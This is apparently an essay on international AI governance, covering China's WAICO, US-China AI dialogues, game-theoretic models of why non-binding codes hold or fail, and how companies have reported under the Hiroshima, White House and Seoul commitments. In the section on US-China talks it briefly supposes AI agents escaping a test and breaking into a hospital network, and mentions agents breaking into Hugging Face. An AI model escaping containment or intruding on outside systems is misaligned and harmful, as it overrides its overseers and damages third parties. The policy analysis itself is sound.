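Countries outside the small group may prefer to join a different one. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with provisional headquarters in the city. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the 2025 summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, where the US skipped the leaders' sessions. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference, mainly from the Global South, which matches the 29 signatories if China is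 one of them.

WAICO is a weak rival so far. It has no Western members and few African ones, and participants in the July meeting thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had done through agreements. Several feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would lead governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

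China probably wanted an institution of its own whether or not the West included it. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the G7 published the Hiroshima code, and Beijing went on to found WAICO even though Britain had invited China to the first AI Safety Summit that November. The Carnegie Endowment considers that invitation prudent, warning that states dissatisfied with an institution may look for a friendlier one or create their own. Exclusion did help China promote WAICO, since Chinese officials could present it as a partnership for countries that Western governments had kept out of an exclusive club.

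The complaint about legitimacy has better support. All 193 UN members had a seat at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and public institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. A code about testing models before release requires nothing of a country with no frontier developer and few data centres, and offers it no obvious benefit. Its government may sign out of goodwill, but it has little reason to enforce the code or to defend it when a large neighbour proposes another one.

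The scientific panel attributed the gap between rich and poor countries to their unequal power to influence how AI develops, as well as their unequal access to it. Some participants in the July meeting called the Geneva session the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the rules.

However, the UN forum is a fragile place to write rules. It has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the panel's mandate lasts three years. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The US sent a senior adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report complaints that the discussion stayed abstract. One speaker saw the UN's best role as coordinating existing institutions. That role would suit a body that can gather everyone and settle facts, but someone else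 would have to write the detailed promises.

### What the US and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two largest holders of compute, have been talking to each other about AI outside any code of conduct since they met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the latest round of talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

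Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two leaders went a little further in Washington that September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. China's account of the deal uses "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

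The published terms give little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain, but neither government has said whether it would have to, how soon, or in what detail. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by an American think tank, lists what a working arrangement would need: shared definitions of incidents, routine exchanges of information, procedures for notification, and a joint review afterwards.

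The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but other governments have only Bessent's word for it. No text defines what counts as taking part, so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target picked by a machine might qualify.

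According to China's written account, as translated in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump told the APEC leaders the same day that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. These remarks are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but accepts a bargain between two governments. That would hurt the prospects of any code, whether it starts with seven states or with all of them.

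Trade policy also hindered talks. On the day of the meeting, new American rules took effect to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had already worsened the prospects for safety talks, because Beijing saw infighting in the Trump administration and did not know whom to talk to.

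Even so, the US and Chinese governments may have more in common on safety than the term "like-minded" implies. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both countries and identifies potential common ground for talks about AI. A Beijing scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects such as safety evaluation and joint exercises. An article from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, proposes starting with misuse by non-state actors, since neither government wants terrorists to have help with a pathogen. States that agree on little else may thus be able to agree on a few dangers, and that could be enough for a rule about them.

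### Rules that outsiders may join

A few governments can write the rules and let others join on stated terms, a middle course between a closed club and a conference of 193 states. The September Call and the Paris Call are both open to newcomers in this way, but they set no test for entry and offer no particular benefit, so joining changes little.

Under Belfield's plan, allies would build an International AI Agency out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, states without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

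For outsiders to accept such an arrangement, the conditions for joining would have to concern conduct. China could require risk assessments before large training runs and let someone check them, but it cannot become a G7-style democracy in order to qualify. If the founders kept "shared values" as a condition, the group would stay limited to like-minded states. Whoever certifies new members would have to apply the same test to the founders. That might embarrass the United States, whose federal policy rules out mandatory licensing and relies on voluntary access to models before release. If the United States led the group but failed the test, few other states would take the test seriously.

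Members would need some assurance that the benefits will last. Singapore signed the September Call, and two months later the US began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips there, with an exemption for companies based in the US. The US had not signed the Call and broke no promise, but the case shows that good conduct under a code currently gives a country no protection from American export policy. After the Anthropic episode in June, few governments would give up much for access that a single government can withdraw overnight. To provide that assurance, the US would have to limit its freedom to cut off members who comply, which would be a lot to ask of any administration.

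Countries that join late would want a vote on later changes, because otherwise they would be accepting other people's rules. Judging by the priorities governments gave in the UN consultations, many would also want practical help. The burden on most of them could be small. If the duties apply only above a high compute threshold, a country where nobody trains frontier models has little to regulate and could join for the help and the vote.

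China would be hard to recruit because the main thing the group could offer it is chips. Amodei's coalition would exclude China from the chip trade, and American controls already restrict what it can buy. If China cannot get the chips however well it regulates its developers, the offer of membership gives it no reason to change. Belfield's separate plan, for a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI, leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Until a coalition is willing to trade something Beijing wants, China will accept its rules mainly through narrow bargains like those Trump and Xi have begun, which would need to be written down.

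## Why states choose a non-binding code, and when it holds

Trump and Xi reportedly reached an oral understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, and the G7's written code is voluntary. Both are informal agreements, which Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. Such agreements can matter a great deal, as when an informal deal ended the Cuban missile crisis.

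### What governments gain by staying informal

Lipson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gives four reasons for keeping an agreement informal. Governments may want to act quickly, skip ratification, keep the terms easy to change, or avoid a formal and visible pledge. The first two reasons explain much about the Hiroshima code, which the G7 leaders adopted within months and without a vote in any parliament. A treaty would have needed the consent of the US Senate, where opponents can attach amendments and conditions.

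Informal deals also attract less notice, so officials can settle sensitive matters away from legislatures and rival ministries. This reason hardly applies to the AI codes, which governments announced at summits, but it fits the unwritten Shenzhen understanding much better.

A government that adopts a code gives up little of its freedom to decide policy for itself. For example, the Trump administration could turn against codes that its predecessor had backed, and doing so did not breach international law or require it to withdraw from anything.

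States may also choose a non-binding code because they are uncertain what the rules should be. The negotiators of an informal text don't have to foresee every case, because they can easily amend it. Guzman and Meyer (2010) add in *International Soft Law* that states depart from rules for two different reasons. A state may want to benefit while others go on complying, or it may want to push the others towards a better rule. Both have milder consequences under soft law, so it suits subjects where today's rule may well look wrong later. Suppose a code names one method of watermarking and researchers then learn to remove the marks. A leading state could switch to a better method and expect the rest to follow, whereas under a treaty it would have to negotiate an amendment or break the law. But a state could also use that freedom just to avoid a burdensome test.

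Treaties can also cope with uncertainty. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds, in a random sample of agreements, that states are more likely to give an agreement an expiry date when the future is harder to predict. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) says that many regulatory treaties put technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote. An AI treaty could put the duty to test in its main text and the compute threshold in such an annex. The need to adapt to changing facts is therefore a weaker argument for a code than speed is.

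Guzman and Meyer also explain why governments might prefer weak penalties. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which nobody else gains, and any retaliation hurts both sides, whereas court-ordered compensation between firms only moves money from one to the other. Suppose a binding rule would cut the chance of a breach from 30% to 20%, but lost trust and retaliation after each breach would then destroy 10 units of value, instead of 4 under a code. The expected loss from these reactions rises by 0.8 units, from 1.2 to 2. Because the binding rule prevents a tenth of a breach on average, it is worth having only if a breach itself does more than 8 units of harm. This reasoning favours codes for minor matters and binding rules where a breach could mean releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

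Parties can easily walk away from an informal agreement. Under the Bretton Woods monetary system, the United States formally promised to convert dollars into gold at $35 an ounce. It could keep that promise only because European central banks had informally agreed not to convert their large dollar holdings. According to Lipson, Germany and France came to believe that the United States had abandoned its own unspoken commitment to restrain inflation, so they abandoned their agreement not to convert, and the system collapsed. Ratifying a treaty is slow, but the debate also brings together legislators, officials and interest groups who will defend the agreement later. A code that leaders adopt by themselves has fewer such defenders when the leaders change.

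### Good compliance with easy rules

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, appears to be a success for soft law. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. President Reagan criticised the treaty and accused the Soviets of violating it, yet his administration kept to its limits until well after it would have expired.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) note in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but let each side increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The limits closely matched what both governments already planned to build, so complying required little change to their plans.

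Their main target was a group of scholars who thought that states mostly keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. Chayes and Chayes, two Harvard scholars of law and public policy and leading members of this group, argue that governments tend to comply for three reasons. Officials can't keep reweighing the pros and cons of every rule, so they follow it unless someone makes a strong case against it. Negotiators have usually written their country's interests into the text, and most officials feel some obligation to keep a promise.

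Chayes and Chayes present this tendency as a working assumption because they think compliance in general can't be measured. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to turn that record into a compliance rate.

When states do fall short of their commitments, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear rules, a lack of capacity or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the rest were developing countries that couldn't report without technical help. If this is the usual pattern, threats are less useful than clear rules, help for states that struggle and a way for every state to see what the others are doing.

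Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, but they note that states choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. To show how such choices can mislead an observer, they imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

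To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements with weak enforcement were rare in their survey. Even under the Montreal Protocol, most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments. Under the old GATT trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, lets retaliation go ahead unless every member objects.

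The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are an exception, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues note, however, that the Soviet system they were meant to restrain was disappearing. Chayes and Chayes would defend a shallow start. The ozone agreement of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required use of the main chemicals to be halved by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. A shallow code may therefore be worth having if its members later make it stricter.

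Each side of this dispute is partly right about AI. Much of the codes' wording is so loose that honest signatories could disagree about what they promised, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Lack of capacity is a poor excuse for the largest developers, since a company that can train a frontier model can write a report about it, but it is a better excuse for a government with no staff who can test one. The codes are also often shallow, as in the Paris Call's clause on outside evaluation. Companies' actions under the codes are weak evidence of the codes' effect unless one can estimate what the companies would have done anyway.

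### Two kinds of promise

Some promises need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. Suppose two governments want to exchange reports on AI incidents and must choose between two formats. Each gets 3 units of benefit if they choose the same format and nothing if they don't. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. The governments may argue beforehand, each preferring its own format, but once both use the same one, neither gains by switching alone. Guzman and Meyer think any text that states the common choice will do here, and a non-binding text is often the easiest to produce.

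A non-binding code is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers have promised to give outside testers two months with every new model before releasing it. Each would gain most by releasing early while the other waits, and lose most by waiting alone. A developer that considers only the current release therefore does better to break the promise, whatever the other does. Both then release early, even though both would be better off if they had kept the promise.

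The main promises in the AI codes divide roughly like this:

| Promise | Kind of problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for incidents or test results | Coordination | Reports are more useful when others can compare them |
| Technical standards, such as a method of watermarking | Mostly coordination | Firms may fight over whose method wins, then gain by matching it |
| Guarding model weights | Mostly self-interest | A theft hurts the owner first, though others may suffer too |
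| Reporting one's own serious incidents | Prisoner's dilemma | Everyone can learn from the report, but its author takes the blame |
| Waiting for outside tests before release | Prisoner's dilemma | A developer that skips the wait gets ahead of one that doesn't |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | Severe prisoner's dilemma | The developer gives up a whole product while rivals may sell theirs |

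One clause can involve both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma. Signatories face the first when they agree on an incident form, and the second when they decide whether to fill it in after an embarrassing failure. Even if every signatory adopts the form, an observer learns very little about whether they will report their failures.

### How much patience compliance takes

In a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play only once, each does better by cheating. If they expect to meet again, the fear of losing later cooperation can deter them. Lipson thinks a state's concern for its reputation depends on much the same things: what it would gain immediately by breaking its word, how much it values the future benefits it would lose, and how much it expects a violation to damage its reputation.

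Take the two developers again, or two governments that answer for them. In each round they receive:

- R if both comply, here 3.
- T for cheating while the other complies, here 5.
- P if both cheat, here 1.

Let q be the chance per round that the other side detects cheating, and let d be the weight a party gives to the next round. At d = 0.8, a benefit one round away counts for 80% of the same benefit now. If either party detects cheating, cooperation ends and both get P in every later round.

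A party that always complies receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to

R / (1 − d).

A party that cheats once and then goes back to complying receives T immediately. From the next round on it gets P for ever if the other side caught it, which has probability q, and R for ever if not. In total that is worth

T + d × [qP + (1 − q)R] / (1 − d).

Complying pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and collecting terms gives

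dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R).

On the left is the expected loss of future cooperation, and on the right the immediate gain from cheating, both on the same scale. Solving for d gives the least patience that will support the promise:

d ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)].

A party that plans to cheat in every round until someone notices faces exactly the same condition.

With the numbers above, the bar is 2 / (2 + 2q). If detection is certain, a party complies as long as it values the next round at least half as much as this one. The bar rises to 0.8 at q = 0.25 and to about 0.91 at q = 0.1. Patience can largely make up for poor detection. Downs and colleagues use a d of 0.95 in their example, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5% per round. A party that patient would comply here even if the chance of detection were only a little above 5%.

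Lipson observes that a violation does less damage to a reputation if nobody sees it, if others find it excusable or if the terms were ambiguous. So q is the chance that others see the conduct and agree that it was a breach. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Chayes and Chayes describe how a special legal unit in the Pentagon checked each test against detailed rules and found that it complied, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. A company that judges its own model against a private reading of "appropriate" is in a similar position. It may be sincere, but its rivals can't tell. Vague wording lowers q even when nobody hides anything.

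Governments can sometimes replace a promise that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. From 1954 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments required special ballast tanks instead, which an inspector can see in port. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive, because violations were easy to see and could be punished. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day.

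### A race for a decisive lead

Now suppose the developers think that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system will gain a lasting advantage, commercial or military. Cheating may then win the whole prize, so T rises. Raising T from 5 to 20 and leaving everything else alone gives these bars:

| Chance of detection per round (q) | Least d when T = 5 | Least d when T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
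| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With the larger prize, the party with a d of 0.95 complies only if the chance of detection is at least 45%.

A race also lowers d, because the threat of ending cooperation is empty if the contest is over before anyone can carry it out. If there is a chance h that someone wins before the next round, a party that would otherwise have a d of 0.95 has one of 0.95 × (1 − h). Even with certain detection, the promise fails at T = 20 once h exceeds about 6%. At T = 5 it holds until h reaches about 47%. (This treats the period after a victory as worth the same to a party whether it cheated or not. If cheating makes victory more likely, the extra benefit belongs in T.)

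Governments act on what they believe they would gain by rushing. If followers can catch up with a leader in a few months, the actual gain is modest, but a government convinced that the lead will be permanent will act as if the gain were large. A code that lasted through several years of ordinary competition could therefore fail quickly if its members came to believe that the next model would give whoever built it first a permanent lead.

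### Where real agreements differ from the model

Governments rarely carry out a threat as extreme as the one in the model, because ending all cooperation over one breach would punish them as well. The ABM Treaty required large radars of a certain type to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, but during the 1980s the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States protested for years and made later arms agreements conditional on progress towards a solution. It never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The case supports Chayes and Chayes's view that a treaty can survive a good deal of misconduct. It also shows that a partner may react slowly to a breach and keep the benefits of the agreement in the meantime.

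States need more patience to sustain cooperation when punishment is milder. If detection is certain but cooperation resumes after two rounds of punishment, the minimum patience required in the first example rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. Downs and colleagues make the same point with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5% cut. Even with permanent punishment, the countries can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts deepen.

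A code is harder to enforce when it has more parties. If one of ten developers cheats, ending the code also punishes the nine that complied, and each of the nine may prefer to leave the punishing to the others. The parties may do better to exclude the cheat from some benefit and continue without it. Downs and colleagues suggest that a group might restrict membership to states that will rarely need to cheat, then set and enforce higher standards among them. This is a better argument for starting with like-minded states than speed alone, although Downs and colleagues admit they don't know whether governments actually have to choose between deeper commitments and broader membership.

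Governments also answer to competing domestic interests. A leader may sign a code sincerely and later face a favored domestic company that wants an exemption. Leaders who expect such pressure have a reason to keep penalties low from the start. Downs and colleagues think this explains the weak penalties in trade agreements, which were high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow some when domestic pressure was strong. Governments with large AI companies may like voluntary codes for the same reason.

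The model also takes q as given, though somebody has to produce the information. Xinyuan Dai complains that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has dominated the study of international institutions since the mid-1980s, while few scholars have examined how those institutions supply information on compliance. Adding penalties may also do harm. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, point to some evidence from private contracts that outside sanctions can weaken the parties' own habits of cooperation, and explore whether the same could happen between states.

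Finally, fear of accidents can change the payoffs. Suppose a developer that skips the tests runs a 10% risk of an accident that would lower its payoff by 10 units. Its expected payoff from cheating, T, falls from 5 to 4, and at q = 0.25 the bar falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. If the accident would lower its payoff by 20 units, T falls to 3, the same as R, and cheating gains it nothing. Accidents that also hurt rivals lower P, so everyone has more to fear from a collapse of cooperation.

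Downs and colleagues grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A change in beliefs about AI accidents could also produce cooperation, but those with the most to gain from rushing would have to share the new beliefs. Most of the leaders who signed the September Call after the incidents of summer 2026 govern countries without a frontier developer, so they already had little to gain from rushing.

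## What companies have done under the codes

Rivals are more likely to keep a promise if each can see whether the other is keeping it. Under the Hiroshima code, most of what outsiders can see comes from a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. G7 ministers committed to some form of monitoring in Trento, Italy, in March 2024. The OECD tested a draft of the reporting framework that summer and launched it in February 2025.

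### How a company reports on itself

The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks (8 questions)
2. Managing risks and securing information (8)
3. Publishing reports on advanced systems (5)
4. Governance and incidents (8)
5. Marking AI-generated content (2)
6. Safety research (4)
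7. Benefits to people and the world (4)

An organization can take part if it comes from a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or from a country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires the organization to answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD expects this to take three to four hours. OECD staff then check that the organization is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the report in full, and the organization is supposed to file a new one within twelve months.

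An organization that files a report gets its name and logo on the OECD's website. The OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. It may remove an organization that files late or turns out to have acted contrary to its own report. But OECD staff don't examine the substance of the reports, so someone else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, would have to find the discrepancy.

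In Part 2 of the form, companies describe how they limit access to unreleased model weights and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. In Part 4, they state whether they share information about incidents, and with whom. The questions are sensible, but companies can answer them in very general terms. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, OpenAI answered the form's first question, on how an organization classifies risks, by pointing to its own Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, models with a "High" capability score need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI did not explain in its answer how it decides what is sufficient.

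### What the first reports allow a reader to compare

By late November 2025, 24 organizations had filed reports, nine of them Japanese and seven American. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, reviews all 24 reports. It also draws on interviews with people who had designed or used the framework, and on a survey that received 110 responses, mostly open-ended. More of the responses came from researchers than from any other group.

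The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused more on particular models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. A bank trying to choose the more careful of two suppliers couldn't rank them if one described its ethics committee and the other described its tests of a single model, even if both were honest.

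Most answers were also hard to verify. Companies described their programmes for attacking their own models but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the form, which often asked whether an organization did something without asking for details. They also found that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which could have said the most, sometimes said less and linked to their own policy documents instead. If a company later changes a linked page, readers can't tell from the report what it was doing when it filed.

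According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty and deter others. The concern is reasonable, since a developer that admits to a failed test would look worse than one that keeps quiet. But filing a report does little for a careful company's reputation if readers can't tell it apart from a careless company's. Bogen and colleagues suspect that this weakens the incentive to file at all. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped develop the framework filed a report, and about half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

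### Version 2.0 and the reports since

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a revised form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. Organizations first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use them, and each question is marked with the roles it suits. Many open questions are now checklists. Developers can indicate, for example, whether they use independent outside testers and whether a government AI safety institute takes part. Another question, which refers to the Seoul commitments, asks how they decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act for themselves, including the controls that restrict them.

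Anyone can count the ticked boxes, so reports should be much easier to compare. The boxes help less with verification, because a developer ticks the same one whether it gave outside testers two months with a model or two days. The OECD also still publishes submissions without reviewing them.

Participation has grown. By 19 November 2026 the OECD's list held 60 reports from 44 organizations. Of these reports, 25 were dated 2025 and 35 were published in October and November 2026. Sixteen of the first 25 organizations had reported again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not, although more than a year had passed since their first reports.

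Most of the 19 newcomers do not build frontier models. Ten are French, in the year of France's G7 presidency, and they include the Paris transport operator RATP. The Canadian developer Cohere is the newcomer whose practices are most relevant to the code. The OECD (2026) designed the new version with small and medium-sized firms in mind, so it wanted this growth. But the number of reports is now a worse guide to how many frontier developers are reporting on their practices. Meta and xAI have never filed a report.

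At the launch, more than 50 organizations pledged to complete the new form, and the OECD (2026) encouraged them to do so by 1 September. The form takes an afternoon to fill in, but only about 20 of the roughly 55 organizations on the OECD's list had a new report online by 19 November. Mistral AI was among those that did not. No pledge contained a binding date and some reports may still be awaiting publication, so it would be unfair to call the rest broken promises.

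### Scoring the promises made to the White House

Outsiders can also compare what companies publish with what they promised. The most systematic attempt covers eight voluntary commitments, older than the Hiroshima code, that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. They resemble the Hiroshima code in content and, like it, have no penalties. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

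Two of the researchers independently made each of the resulting 480 decisions, citing a source and a quotation, and agreed in 75.6% of cases. The whole team settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a commitment simply to "protecting children".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The commitment on the security of model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. No company met all three of its indicators, which were security practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

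The promise to protect weights may well be among the best kept, despite its scores, because companies have good reasons of their own to guard them. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that publishes the details of its security may help an intruder, and that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so they argue that the others could probably disclose more without harm.

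The scores can also overstate how well companies did. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for child protection because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

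The results for individual indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The data end in 2024 and cover promises to one government, so they reveal little about what these companies do now. They do give a fair idea of what an outsider can learn when companies are asked to follow a code but seldom to prove that they have.

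### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblowing, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. The index also records each company's status under the voluntary codes.

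| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Hiroshima report | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Filed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Filed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Filed | C |
| Meta | Signed | Published | None | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | None | None | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | None | D− |
| xAI | Signed | Published | None | F |
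| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | None | F |
| Mistral AI | Signed | None | None | F |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments predicts very little about its grade. Signatories received grades from C+ to F, and Alibaba, which did not sign, did better than two companies that did. The three companies that filed a Hiroshima report ranked highest, but filing and grades are not independent, because filing was one of the 37 indicators that the experts considered. The three Chinese companies probably could not have filed under the OECD's eligibility rules.

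The grades reflect the experts' own standards rather than the terms of any code. One indicator is whether a company's leaders have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which isn't in any of the codes. Each expert also decided how to weigh the indicators within an area. Like Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies say and finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but publishes little about them.

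### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 largely avoids that problem, because a signatory that has not published one has plainly broken the promise.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and studies how companies manage their risks. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also count 12 in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Instead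 of a frontier AI safety policy, IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026. The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company might argue that they no longer apply because it has stopped building models at the frontier. That argument would be harder for Mistral to make, since it later signed the Paris Call, which also concerns frontier AI.

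So 60% of the signatories delivered the document. The documents themselves are uneven:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Measures to secure model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Plans to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

According to METR, Cohere's framework has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting, although the Seoul commitments call for both. Readers therefore can't learn from it when Cohere would hold a model back. Cohere deals mainly with risks in particular uses of its models, such as discriminatory outputs.

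Companies can also revise what they have published. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. In some cases the pledge now depends on what competitors do. For example, a developer whose model could help a novice make a pathogen might be allowed to continue before its safeguards were ready if a rival was about to release something equally dangerous.

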